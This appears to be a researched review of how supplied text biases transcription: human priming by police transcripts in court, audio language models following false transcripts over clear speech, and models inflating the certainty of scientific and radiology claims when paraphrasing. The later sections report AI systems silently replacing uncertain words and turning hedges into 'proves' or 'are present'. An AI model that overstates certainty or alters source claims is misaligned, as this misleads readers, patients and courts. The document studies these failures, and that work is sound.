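| Phrase | First transcript | Second transcript, after seeing the phrase | Second transcript, without seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 24 of 30 | 4 of 31 |
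| "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | 7 of 31 | 0 of 30 |

The last column shows results for people who listened again without seeing the phrase, a comparison the Bain experiment lacked. Some of them came to hear "Adelaide bank account", but far fewer than among those who had seen it.

Asking people to find a phrase implies that it is there, which may have encouraged some to say they heard it. But both groups had the same instruction, and most of those looking for the "pact" phrase did not find it. A suggestion apparently works better when it roughly fits the sounds. Fraser rejects the conclusion that people will hear anything they are told to hear.

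The invented phrase also affected how people heard the rest of the recording. Before seeing it, two of the 76 participants wrote "bank" when transcribing the first 15 seconds of the recording. Afterwards 11 of 30 did, although the syllables that suggest "Adelaide bank account" come later. Several said they could hear more now that they knew what the recording was about. A single wrong phrase in a transcript can therefore give listeners a false idea of the topic, which helps them "hear" other words that fit it.

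Agreement among listeners who have all read the same words is weak evidence that the words are right. All 37 listeners found the phrase, but Fraser concludes that nobody knows what the speaker said. The phrase does not account for other syllables before, between and after the ones that seem to support it, and 23 of the 24 people who wrote it down could not add any words around it.

A supplied transcript has more influence on listeners who know the story behind the recording. *The power and persistence of contextual priming* (Fraser and Stevenson, 2014) reports two experiments that used a recording and an inaccurate police transcript from an Australian murder case. Participants in the first experiment knew nothing about the case, while those in the second began by reading about it and about the question the recording was supposed to settle. This background could dramatically increase their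 acceptance of the transcript. Jurors have always learned about the case before they hear a recording.

### Why courts allow police transcripts

Australian courts treat the recording itself as the evidence and assume that understanding speech takes only common knowledge, so the jury decides what a recording contains. In the 1987 case of Butera, which concerned recordings in foreign languages, the High Court held that jurors could also have a transcript to help them understand the recording. The police usually prepare this transcript. Officers who have listened to a recording many times can count as "ad hoc experts", so the court can admit their transcript as opinion evidence.

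Courts have practical reasons for giving jurors investigators' transcripts. Investigators often do make out more of a recording than other people can, and jurors who follow the transcript can hear things they would otherwise miss. Some phonetics experts, including French, supported the practice in Australian courts in the 1990s. French changed his mind as research accumulated on how expectations affect what people hear, and after he repeatedly saw police transcripts with incriminating words that were demonstrably wrong.

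French and Fraser accept that familiarity with a case can help officers recognise names and topics correctly, and they attribute the officers' advantage to this familiarity rather than to repeated listening. The same knowledge can also mislead officers. In one police transcript, "showed the man the ticket" became "shot a man to kill". Harrington described another case to a House of Lords committee in *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*. The police thought that two speakers were discussing quantities of drugs, but the speakers were talking about how much weight they could lift at the gym.

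The law recognises that police transcripts can be wrong, and it has several safeguards:

- The defence checks the transcript and tries to agree a version with the prosecution.
- If they can't agree, either side may call experts, and the jury may receive more than one version.
- The judge listens to disputed passages before deciding what the jury may see.
- The judge tells jurors that the transcript is only an aid, that they should listen carefully, and that they should trust their own hearing if it differs.

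Each safeguard relies on people comparing the recording with words they have already seen. The experiments suggest that many of them will confidently hear those words. Showing them an alternative version may not help either, since about half of one group in the Bain experiment accepted "I shot the prick" just after most of the group had accepted "I can't breathe". Telling jurors to listen carefully doesn't remove the problem, because the students were listening carefully too.

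A transcript's influence is hard to avoid, even for a judge who doubts its accuracy. Before the retrial of Jason Roberts for the murder of two police officers in Victoria, Australia, detectives amended an outside agency's transcripts of several recordings. Two forensic linguists objected that anyone with inside knowledge of the case might mishear. In a 2021 ruling, Justice Kaye accepted that the transcripts might be wrong and gave them "particularly limited weight". He then listened to the disputed passages himself and decided what they contained. McMahon and Fraser explain in *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings* (2023) that checking a recording against a transcript is itself likely to prime the listener, so this kind of safeguard can make an error worse.

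The case against the safeguards still rests partly on inference. The participants were students and volunteers, and Fraser and Kinoshita see no reason to think that judges and lawyers would do better. The participants also did not discuss the recording as a group, as jurors do. Both recordings are extreme, because one passage may contain no words and the other is mostly unintelligible. The percentages therefore show how strong priming can be in very poor audio, but they don't estimate how often a transcript misleads people about ordinary recordings.

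In other ways the participants had an easier task than jurors. They knew they were in an experiment on hearing, could replay the difficult passage as often as they liked, and heard it once without a transcript, whereas jurors usually have the transcript in front of them when they first hear a recording.

Playing a poor recording without a transcript isn't a good solution either. French and Fraser expect that most jurors would understand little or nothing of it, and that some might imagine far more than is there. They compare such a recording to a smudged fingerprint. If experts can't identify the print, a court doesn't ask a detective for a personal opinion and let the jury decide.

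### Listening before reading

Forensic speech experts try to form their own view of a recording before they see anyone else's. They typically start with no information about the case and write several drafts before they receive relevant, reliable details, such as the names of people the speakers might mention. French and Fraser call this "sequential unmasking". The experts document each stage so that a reader can see which words appeared only after the transcriber learned something new.

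Two or more transcribers nearly always take part if possible. Some laboratories have one person check another's draft, while others compare drafts written independently. Given the evidence about priming, independent drafts are the better test because the second listener hasn't read the first one's guesses. The experts also write a report on the limits of the recording and acknowledge in their transcripts that parts of it may be unintelligible.

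Harrington cites an estimate from Richard Rhodes, a practitioner in the field, that one minute of indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 minutes to transcribe, not counting preparation and the report. The work is also lightly regulated. In the UK, experts do not have to show that they are competent, or that their methods work, before they produce a transcript for court.

To make this kind of care routine, French and Fraser propose teams of trained transcribers who work for the police or another public body but stay separate from investigations. Police officers could still supply information at a suitable stage, but they would not be responsible for the transcript. In 2019 four senior Australian judges met linguists and acknowledged that the linguists' concerns about the problem were valid. By 2023 a working group set up by the Supreme Court of Victoria was considering reform.

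Comparing independent transcripts also shows how much of a recording is open to doubt. Love and Wright compared eight professional transcribers' versions of a smartphone recording of five people talking in a busy restaurant for just over four minutes. The transcribers had specialist training and followed the same written conventions, but their transcripts ranged from 656 to 883 words.

Love and Wright divided the conversation into 170 turns, a turn being one person's stretch of talk. All eight transcribers wrote exactly the same words for only five of them, and the longest of these was "yeah it is". For 78 turns, no two versions matched. More than half of the transcribers agreed in only 39. This is a strict test, since a single missing "ooh" counts as a difference, but many of the differences affected the meaning:

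| Some transcribers wrote | Others wrote |
|---|---|
| "that's what I said" | "that's what I was thinking" |
| "what's in the chicken breast" | "want some chicken breast in there" |
| "I can't see in this light" | "can you see in this light?" |
| "don't get too excited" | nothing |

They also disagreed about who was speaking, with an agreement score of only 0.408. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.667 poor. In a criminal case, it could matter a great deal whether the transcript has "said" or "was thinking", and which speaker it names.

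Nobody knows exactly what the diners said, so the study measures disagreement between transcribers, not error. When one transcriber wrote a sentence that the other seven lacked, that person may have heard better than the others or may have imagined it. Comparing the eight transcripts shows where the wording is in doubt, while someone who read only one could think its words were certain.

The transcribers could express doubt by marking a stretch of speech as unclear or adding a question mark to the speaker's label. But for their comparison, Love and Wright counted unclear turns as omissions and treated doubtful labels as certain. The study therefore can't show whether the transcribers recognised where others would disagree with them.

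People without training seem to become more cautious as a recording gets worse. For Harrington (2026), in *Transcription in noise*, 135 people from across the UK each transcribed 24 short extracts from mock police interviews, with different amounts of added noise:

| Power of the speech | Words right | Omissions, as a share of errors | Wrong words, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times that of the noise | 84.4% | 57.2% | 34.4% |
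| Equal to the noise | 69.2% | 64.1% | 29.8% |
| Half that of the noise | 49.4% | 73.1% | 22.8% |

Omissions were the participants' most common error at every noise level. In CrisperWhisper's transcripts of clear speech, wrong words were more common than omissions, although the recordings were too different for a direct comparison. The participants' caution did not stop the number of wrong words from rising with the noise, though wrong words became a smaller share of the errors. In the worst condition, one participant turned a remark about never getting to know the people who worked somewhere into "It's hard when you spend all day working". Anyone who read that before listening could be primed to hear it.

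### Correcting an automatic draft

Someone checking a speech recogniser's draft listens with a suggested wording already in front of them. Harrington and her colleagues at the University of York asked participants to find and correct the errors in an automatic transcript. In one place the speaker had said "But yeah, no", but the recogniser had written "Yeah I know", which turned a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of the participants corrected it.

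Harrington reported to the Lords committee that many other errors also survived, including some that changed the meaning significantly. The evidence gives neither the number of participants nor an overall correction rate, so the 40% figure, which applies to one error, may not be typical. Some participants may have missed that error through haste. To separate inattention from priming, researchers would have to compare these participants with others who transcribed the same passage from scratch.

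Priming is still probably part of the explanation, because "Yeah I know" sounds like the real words and makes sense as a reply. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley predicted in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, an earlier summary of their work on CrisperWhisper, that errors with these two properties would be the hardest to spot.

A suggestion can mislead people even when its source has no interest in the outcome. "Adelaide bank account" had nothing to do with anyone's theory of the case, yet it persuaded every listener who looked for it. A recogniser's transcript could therefore mislead people, as a detective's can, even though a recogniser has no theory about who committed the crime.

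Harrington thinks automatic transcription should not currently be used for poor-quality forensic recordings. For clearer recordings, such as police interviews, she would allow it as a first draft within a carefully managed process. The York result suggests that, even for these recordings, it is not enough for one person to read the draft while listening and correct what looks wrong. Someone could, for example, transcribe the most important passages before seeing the draft and then compare the two versions.

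Police forces may not wait for such a process. Responses to a freedom of information request showed that several forces in England and Wales were exploring automatic transcription of emergency calls and body-worn camera footage. Some evidence storage systems already offer a transcript at the click of a button. Harrington warns that an unreliable transcript could prime the officers working on a case long before any expert hears the recording.

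The Lords committee opened its inquiry into transcripts in the criminal courts in July 2025. The inquiry covered forensic audio as well as interviews with suspects, witnesses and victims, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. It led to a letter to the minister Sarah Jones in December 2025, and the government responded in February 2026. UK Parliament's *Police transcription* (2025), the inquiry's list of publications, contains no separate report.

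Priming also makes it harder to choose how to mark an unclear word. A tentative guess such as "station(??)" preserves the uncertainty but can still prime someone who then plays the recording to hear "station". The suggestions in the 2021 Bain experiment were also tentative, beginning with "some people think they hear", yet about half of the students accepted the wrong one. A plain "[unintelligible]" gives the reader less information but avoids priming the next listener. Software could show the gap first and reveal the recogniser's guess only after the listener has written down their own.

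## Whether audio models follow a supplied text over the sound

If a user gives an audio language model a recording with a draft transcript that doesn't match it and asks what the speaker said, the model often follows the transcript, even when the speech is clear. Researchers call this tendency text dominance. It partly resembles human priming.

In a typical audio model, an encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, as in a speech recogniser. A small network called an adapter converts these into the form that the language model uses for written tokens. The language model receives the converted recording, the user's instructions and any transcript as one sequence, and can draw on all of it when writing its answer. The design doesn't give the recording priority over the text, so which one the model relies on depends on its training.

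### A false transcript of clear speech

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, measured text dominance with short clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences:

1. Software changed one element of a clip's transcript: a number, an adjective, a time expression, or the presence of a "not". For example, "his three daughters" became "his two daughters".
2. A language model wrote a question with two possible answers, one matching the recording and the other matching the altered transcript.
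3. The model under test received the recording, the altered transcript and the question. The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the model to answer from what it heard.

The 57,602 items cover English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. The score is the Text Dominance Ratio:

ratio = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the audio)

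| Model | Correct with audio alone | Text Dominance Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% |

Gemini got fewer than 3% of the questions wrong with audio alone, so failure to understand the speech can't explain most of its result. That failure may explain more of Qwen2-Audio's result.

Billa also replaced the recording with a Whisper transcript, using only items where Whisper had the key word right. Gemini and GPT-4o then chose between two texts, with the same hints about which to trust. Gemini followed the wrong text in 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. Both models could follow the hints, but did so much less reliably when the correct information came as sound.

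The ratio varied with the language. Gemini's was 8.1% in English and 31.8% in Chinese, while Qwen2-Audio's was lower in Chinese than in English. All four models did worst when the altered transcript added a "not". This is worrying because recognisers make the same kind of error. CrisperWhisper, for example, turned "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that".

Billa then tried other prompts on Gemini, in English and Japanese:

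| Prompt | Text Dominance Ratio |
|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors (standard) | 19.0% |
| Ignore the transcript completely | 7.9% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
| The transcript may contain errors; transcribe the audio first, then answer | 33.0% |

The fall from 19.0% to 3.8% is a relative cut of 80%. The rise from 19.0% to 33.0% is 14 percentage points, or about 74% in relative terms, though the paper's abstract gives it as 14%.

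Billa concludes that the model extracts the right information from the sound but relies too much on the text, so reducing that reliance helps. The model could also have achieved the 80% cut without using the sound. Each question had only two answers, so once it's clear that someone has altered the transcript, the model can reject the answer that matches it. This wouldn't work on an ordinary draft, where most of the words are right.

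Billa's explanation for the rise is that writing a transcription makes the model rely even more on text. The model may also have copied the false word into its own transcription, then answered from that. The prompt's wording could have contributed too, because the version printed in the paper omits the standard prompt's second warning. Whatever the cause, having a model transcribe a recording again is a poor way to check an earlier draft if that draft is still in the prompt.

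### Whether the sound gets through

A model might follow the text because it never registered the sound properly, or because it registered the sound and didn't use it. Better audio processing would help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

Billa tested this by retraining parts of Ultravox on conflicting examples. Retraining only the adapter raised the ratio from 49.4% to 75.9%, while retraining only the language model lowered it to 25.5%. These results seem to place the problem in the language model, but the retrained language model may have learned to pick whichever answer the transcript contradicted. It chose the correct answer in about 75% of the conflicts, where the transcript was false, but only 56% of the time with audio alone, where guessing would score 50%.

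In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used items adapted from Billa's to study which components of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox mattered most for answering from text. They then replaced those components' activity with average values. On adjectives, the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that followed the audio rose from 33% to 82%. The intervention is close to deleting the transcript from the prompt, so the result confirms that the sound was usable but doesn't show exactly how the text overrode it.

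Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the transcript came after the recording, and in about half when the transcript came first. In models of this type, a position in the sequence can't draw on later ones, so a transcript that comes after the recording can't change how the model represents the sound. The error must arise afterwards, when the model combines the two.

Two other studies reach similar conclusions, but mainly about tone of voice, background noise and the speaker's identity, which matter less for a transcript than the words do. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on clips such as a young boy's voice speaking an elderly woman's lines. In one condition the words conflicted with the sound, in another the words fitted the sound but the prompt described it falsely, and in a third both the words and the prompt were misleading.

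When only the words were misleading, no model named the speaker's emotion correctly more than 14.6% of the time. Random guessing among the four emotions would score 25%. With both kinds of misleading text, no model exceeded 3.4%. People also found these clips hard, scoring 51.7% on a sample.

Xiong and colleagues argue that the models register the sound but don't act on it, citing a "sensitivity" score that is often above 60%. The score measures how often a change in the voice, so that it no longer matches the words, changes whether a model's answer is marked right or wrong. But a model that ignored the sound and always named the emotion in the words would get a perfect score, because it would be right when happy words came in a happy voice and wrong when the same words came in a sad one.

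The benchmark's results on speakers are better evidence. People identified the speaker's age and sex correctly in every clip they heard. The model SALMONN was right 72.8% of the time when the words were misleading, but only 7.3% of the time when the prompt was misleading, even though the words then matched the voice. It could evidently use the voice, but stopped doing so when the prompt contradicted it. Newer models did not always do better. Across all three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 30.7% of speakers, compared with 47.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

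Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, traced the problem through Qwen2-Audio's circuits, the internal components that carry out a task. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that the adapter passes to the language model, and it identified the speaker's sex correctly every time. The model could also use tone of voice, since it identified 54.1% of emotions from audio alone, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But when a written claim conflicted with the emotion in the voice, the model followed the claim in 98.7% of cases.

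They then blocked parts of the model from drawing on the false claim. Blocking only the position where the answer appears made almost no difference, because the model had already copied the claim into the positions in between. Blocking every later position raised correct answers about the speaker from 6.7% to 71.7%, but lowered accuracy on items without a conflict from 100% to 80%. A narrower block worked better when the model wrote free descriptions. It cut the share of descriptions that repeated a false claim about the speaker from 100% to 43.3%, with no loss of accuracy on items without a conflict.

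This is good evidence that the model represents the sound, but it comes from only one model and a few items. It is less certain that there is a fix for cases where the text and audio conflict over the words. Cho and colleagues reported that copying the model's later representation of the sound back into earlier layers raised the share of answers that followed the audio by 16 percentage points in Qwen2-Audio. When Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 300 similar items, the share rose only from 20.7% to 21.3%, possibly because they used different synthetic voices.

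### Correcting a draft without the recording

A common workflow gives a language model only a speech recogniser's draft to correct. Without the audio, the model can't distinguish a strange word that the speaker really said from a recognition error, so it chooses whichever wording is more plausible.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separated the good and bad effects of such corrections:

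improvement in word error rate = words repaired − words damaged + added words removed

Each term is a share of the words in the reference transcript. A corrector can therefore damage many correct words without raising the error rate, as long as it repairs or removes as many wrong ones. They also counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash introduced an error into a draft that had none:

| Recordings | Gemini's own draft: without audio | with audio | Another recogniser's draft: without audio | with audio |
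|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

When Gemini corrected its own drafts without audio, the prompt told it to leave a passage unchanged if unsure. It still changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another case, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and Whisper wrote "oxyconosol". Without audio, Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. The word error rate stayed the same because one wrong word replaced another. But a careful reader might have queried "oxyconosol", and the change removed the only sign that the word was in doubt.

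Corrections without audio were sometimes useful, as when Gemini changed "forxa" to the correct drug name, "forxiga". The overall error rate on its own medical drafts appeared to fall slightly, although Gemini introduced errors into about one in eight of the correct drafts. With audio, it kept more of the speakers' "uh"s, which counted as errors because the reference left them out.

The percentages in the table include changes that affect only spelling. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), a study of speakers with a condition that affects their articulation, 37.1% of the transcripts that one corrector appeared to break had mismatched contractions. The prompts with and without audio also differed in other ways, so the audio may not account for all of the improvement. Even with the recording, GPT Audio broke 21.3% of the correct drafts in one collection and 31.4% in another.

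Several methods reduce the damage. *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* reports that correctors trained for the task left error-free drafts almost unchanged. Another method gives the corrector the recogniser's confidence in each word. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), an ordinary corrector changed a correct "teased" to "asked", a much more common word in its training data, but a corrector with the confidence scores kept "teased".

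Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, had the language model first decide whether a draft transcript contained any error, then propose similar-sounding words, and finally check its reasoning. On one set of Chinese recordings, GPT-4o's corrections with this method lowered a recogniser's character error rate from 5.06% to 4.32%. If the final check fails, the method returns the original draft but does not mark the doubtful word.

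### How far the comparison with priming goes

Models and people both change their answers because of a suggestion that adds no evidence, and a general warning doesn't prevent it. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest parallel to the human experiments, testing five models on questions about speech, music and other sounds, and on spoken arithmetic and ethics problems. Building a false answer into the request, as in "analyze the provided audio about" the wrong thing, overturned more correct answers on average than asking "Are you sure?" afterwards.

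But human priming works best when the suggestion roughly fits an unclear recording. Audio models accept "two" when the speaker clearly said "three", even though the words sound quite different. None of these conflict tests gave a model a guess for a word that nobody could make out, so they don't measure text dominance where human priming is strongest.

Hints about names and topics also seem to affect models less than people, at least in plain transcription. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) re-transcribed about 10.6 hours of interviews from Alaska on worn cassettes, with and without a list of local names and terms. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the typical change in word error rate was 0.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. In a later count, surplus mentions of the listed terms rose from 18 to 48 with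 the list, but the transcripts also captured 75 more of the 961 real mentions. *PROFASR-BENCH* (2025) found that even misleading descriptions didn't reliably harm two small models' transcripts. Neither study supplied a complete false transcript, which might have had a stronger effect.

Models can also fill gaps in sound as people do. When noise replaces part of a word, listeners often hear the whole word, an illusion called phonemic restoration. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) includes it among seven illusions that depend partly on learned expectations. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the usual human answer on 70.7% of the items for these illusions. But it was right on only 53.5% of the ordinary sounds used for comparison, so some of the agreement may be guesswork.

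Unlike a person, who can't unhear a suggestion, a model can start again in a new session without the draft transcript. Its new transcript may still contain invented words, but they can't come from the draft. Someone checking an important passage could therefore have the model transcribe the recording alone and then compare the result with the draft, much as forensic experts listen to a recording before reading a transcript of it.

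## How paraphrasing and news rewriting change the certainty of a claim

A language model that paraphrases a written sentence has the full text of the source, so noise can't explain a lost hedge. Models still often change how certain a claim sounds, and most raise the certainty more often than they lower it. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Irvine measured how often models do this when rewriting scientific findings and radiology reports.

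### Counting changes in certainty

The Irvine team's measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites that express a different degree of certainty from their source:

certainty distortion = share of rewrites more certain than the source + share less certain than the source

One of the scientific findings concerns how happy people are after having a child. According to the finding, if a birth is a positive life event, the response "may be strongest when the event is first experienced". Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite paraphrased this as "is strongest during the first experience". It also replaced the opening "if" with "considering", which turned the condition into an assumption. This rewrite counts as an upward shift in certainty.

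Another finding was that higher crop yields were "shown to be more effective" at saving land when combined with other measures. A rewrite that began "The results suggest" counted as a downward shift in certainty.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, acted as the judge and compared each rewrite with its source. It could rate either text "slightly" or "clearly" more confident, or rate them as not clearly different. Its ratings agreed well with the pooled judgements of human readers.

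The scientific material was 397 one-sentence findings. The medical material was 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital, half chosen for sounding uncertain and half for sounding certain. Five models rewrote them: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Task | Certainty distortion, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64% |
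| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase or simplify a radiology sentence | 12.5% to 38.3% |

In the news task, each model was instructed to imagine it was a New York Times journalist. One source sentence said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 instead wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this.

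The lower figures for radiology don't necessarily mean that models handle medical doubt better. The scientific paraphrase prompt told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which discourages them from keeping a hedge's original wording. The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt told models to preserve all clinical information.

Most of the shifts were slight. Counting only the rewrites that were "clearly" more or less confident lowers distortion in the news task to between 4.3% and 15.6%. A second scorer, a smaller model trained on human ratings of certainty, also found less distortion than the main judge. It found distortion in 29% to 42% of the five models' news rewrites and 25% to 36% of their scientific paraphrases. The headline figure of 75% therefore depends on the judge and on counting small differences. A slight shift in a radiology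 report could still matter more than a clear one in a magazine.

### Which way the certainty moves

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. This table shows how many upward shifts each model made for every downward one, averaged over the two tasks in each field:

| Model | Science | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | between 1.5 and 2.0 | 1.9 |
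| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | between 1.5 and 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | between 1.5 and 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Llama was the only model that lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology. It made 19.9% of the radiology sentences less certain, about twice the rate of any other model. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty almost equally often in science but had the strongest tendency to raise it in radiology, so a model's behaviour in one field does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

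Some imbalance could arise because hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than definite ones do. The Irvine team checked this by comparing the most and least certain quarters of the sources. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, but the models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific sentences that were already confident. For example, one source sentence was "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact", and Gemini wrote that the analysis "proves" this.

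Shortening is part of the explanation, since hedges take up words and are easy to cut, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But even among news rewrites whose length was within one word of the source, several models raised the certainty of roughly half. These models were replacing cautious words with confident ones as well as deleting them.

The tendency also appeared in longer texts. The team had the same five models paraphrase 500 research abstracts from 2020 and summarise each in one sentence, then compared the findings that appeared in both versions. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of these findings, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The team has not validated the judge against human readers for whole abstracts, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

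### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Text often passes through several rewrites, for example when someone summarises a summary. To imitate this, the Irvine team had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output to produce five versions, and compared each version with the original.

In science, the first rewrite caused most of the distortion, but in radiology, shifts toward greater certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Half of the original sentences were already definite, so the share was probably higher among the hedged ones. Shifts toward less certainty barely increased and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

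One radiology sentence began "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs. In later versions, the wording changed to "may be present" and then to "are present". A reader who compared each version only with the previous one might accept the first change, because "could" and "may" are close in meaning. In the two models whose sequences the team examined in detail, radiology sentences that had become more certain than their source rarely returned to the original level of certainty.

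The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the scientific ones, partly because the team selected uncertain radiology sentences. This gave the models more hedging to weaken at each step, but the experiment doesn't show that the difference caused the accumulation. The team also didn't run the same test with people, who might drift in the same way.

### Larger models and better instructions

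The Irvine team repeated two of the tasks with larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In this table, the first figure in each pair is the share of rewrites that became more certain, and the second is the share that became less certain:

| Model | Science rewritten as news | Radiology paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% / 21.1% | 20.8% / 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% / 24.4% | 9.8% / 1.3% |
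| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% / 31.0% | 16.2% / 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% / 25.2% | 19.9% / 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% / 26.7% | 11.4% / 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% / 24.0% | 17.4% / 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% / 26.7% | 14.8% / 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% / 19.6% | 15.5% / 3.1% |

Larger Claude models inflated certainty less in news, but size made no consistent difference in radiology. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of scientific findings about twice as often as it raised it, although its overall distortion was slightly higher than GPT-5.4 nano's. GPT-5.4 mini judged its own rewrites here, but the second scorer ranked the GPT models in the same order. These figures don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

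Random variation doesn't explain the distortion either. Models normally choose each token partly at random, but when a setting called temperature is 0, they always choose the most probable one. When the team used this setting for the science tasks, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty. The most probable wording was therefore often more confident than the source.

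The team then tested whether better instructions would help, again on the science tasks. It added three requests one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. These are the averages for the five original models:

| Instructions | Distortion in paraphrase | Distortion in news |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 50.6% | 64.3% |
| All three requests added | 40.1% | 41.9% |

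The first two requests reduced distortion somewhat, but shifts in certainty were still more often upward than downward. The two became about equally common only after the explicit request about certainty. Even then, about 40% of the rewrites were either more certain or less certain than their sources. Someone who compared only the average certainty of the sources and the rewrites could conclude that the prompt had worked, because the upward and downward errors would cancel out.

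The team suggests having a second model compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change how certain a claim is, but has not tested this.

### How often people do the same

People also strengthen scientific claims when they write about them. The Irvine team applied its measure to human-written news reports of the same 397 findings and found distortion in 23.9%, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the five models. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more information than a single sentence and were not trying to rewrite it. The team had also kept only findings whose news version closely matched the original, which may have excluded some of the worst human distortions.

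Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) studied human exaggeration in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*. They compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. For studies that had found only a correlation, they rated the wording on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top.

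A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Exaggerated press releases did not attract significantly more coverage, so universities apparently gained little from them.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with material from 2014 and 2015. They found stronger causal claims in 27% of press releases and 49% of news stories, and the link between the two was as strong as before. An earlier finding about exaggerated health advice did not replicate. One difficulty was deciding what counts as exaggeration, since a newspaper may reasonably add advice that would be out of place in a research paper.

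The human rates also depend on how finely researchers divide the scale. Readers don't consistently treat "might cause" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with". When researchers stopped counting changes among these phrases, the rate for the 2011 press releases fell from 33% to 19%. The same problem affects the Irvine figures, because a judge that counts every small change in wording will find more distortion than most readers would.

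*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) used this coarser scale to compare press releases from before and after the 2014 paper. Overstatement fell from 28% to 13%. The sample was small, and the fall may have had other causes, but it suggests that press officers can write short, appealing text without overstating the findings.

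Claims are often overstated in the source as well. In the 2020 study, an estimated 40% of the papers that reported only correlations already made causal claims. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of claims in different parts of research papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model that reads only the abstract can summarise it faithfully and still give readers too much confidence in the research.

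According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedges such as "may" and "suggest" were 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts written after language models came into wide use than in earlier ones, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" were about as common as before. This is consistent with researchers using language models to edit their abstracts, but other changes in the field could have had the same effect.

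### Summaries that widen a claim

A summary can keep a hedge and still overstate a finding. In one medical trial, patients who took aspirin after hip or knee surgery for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. The word "suggests" is suitably cautious, but the summary turns a result about particular patients over 90 days into a general statement about two drugs.

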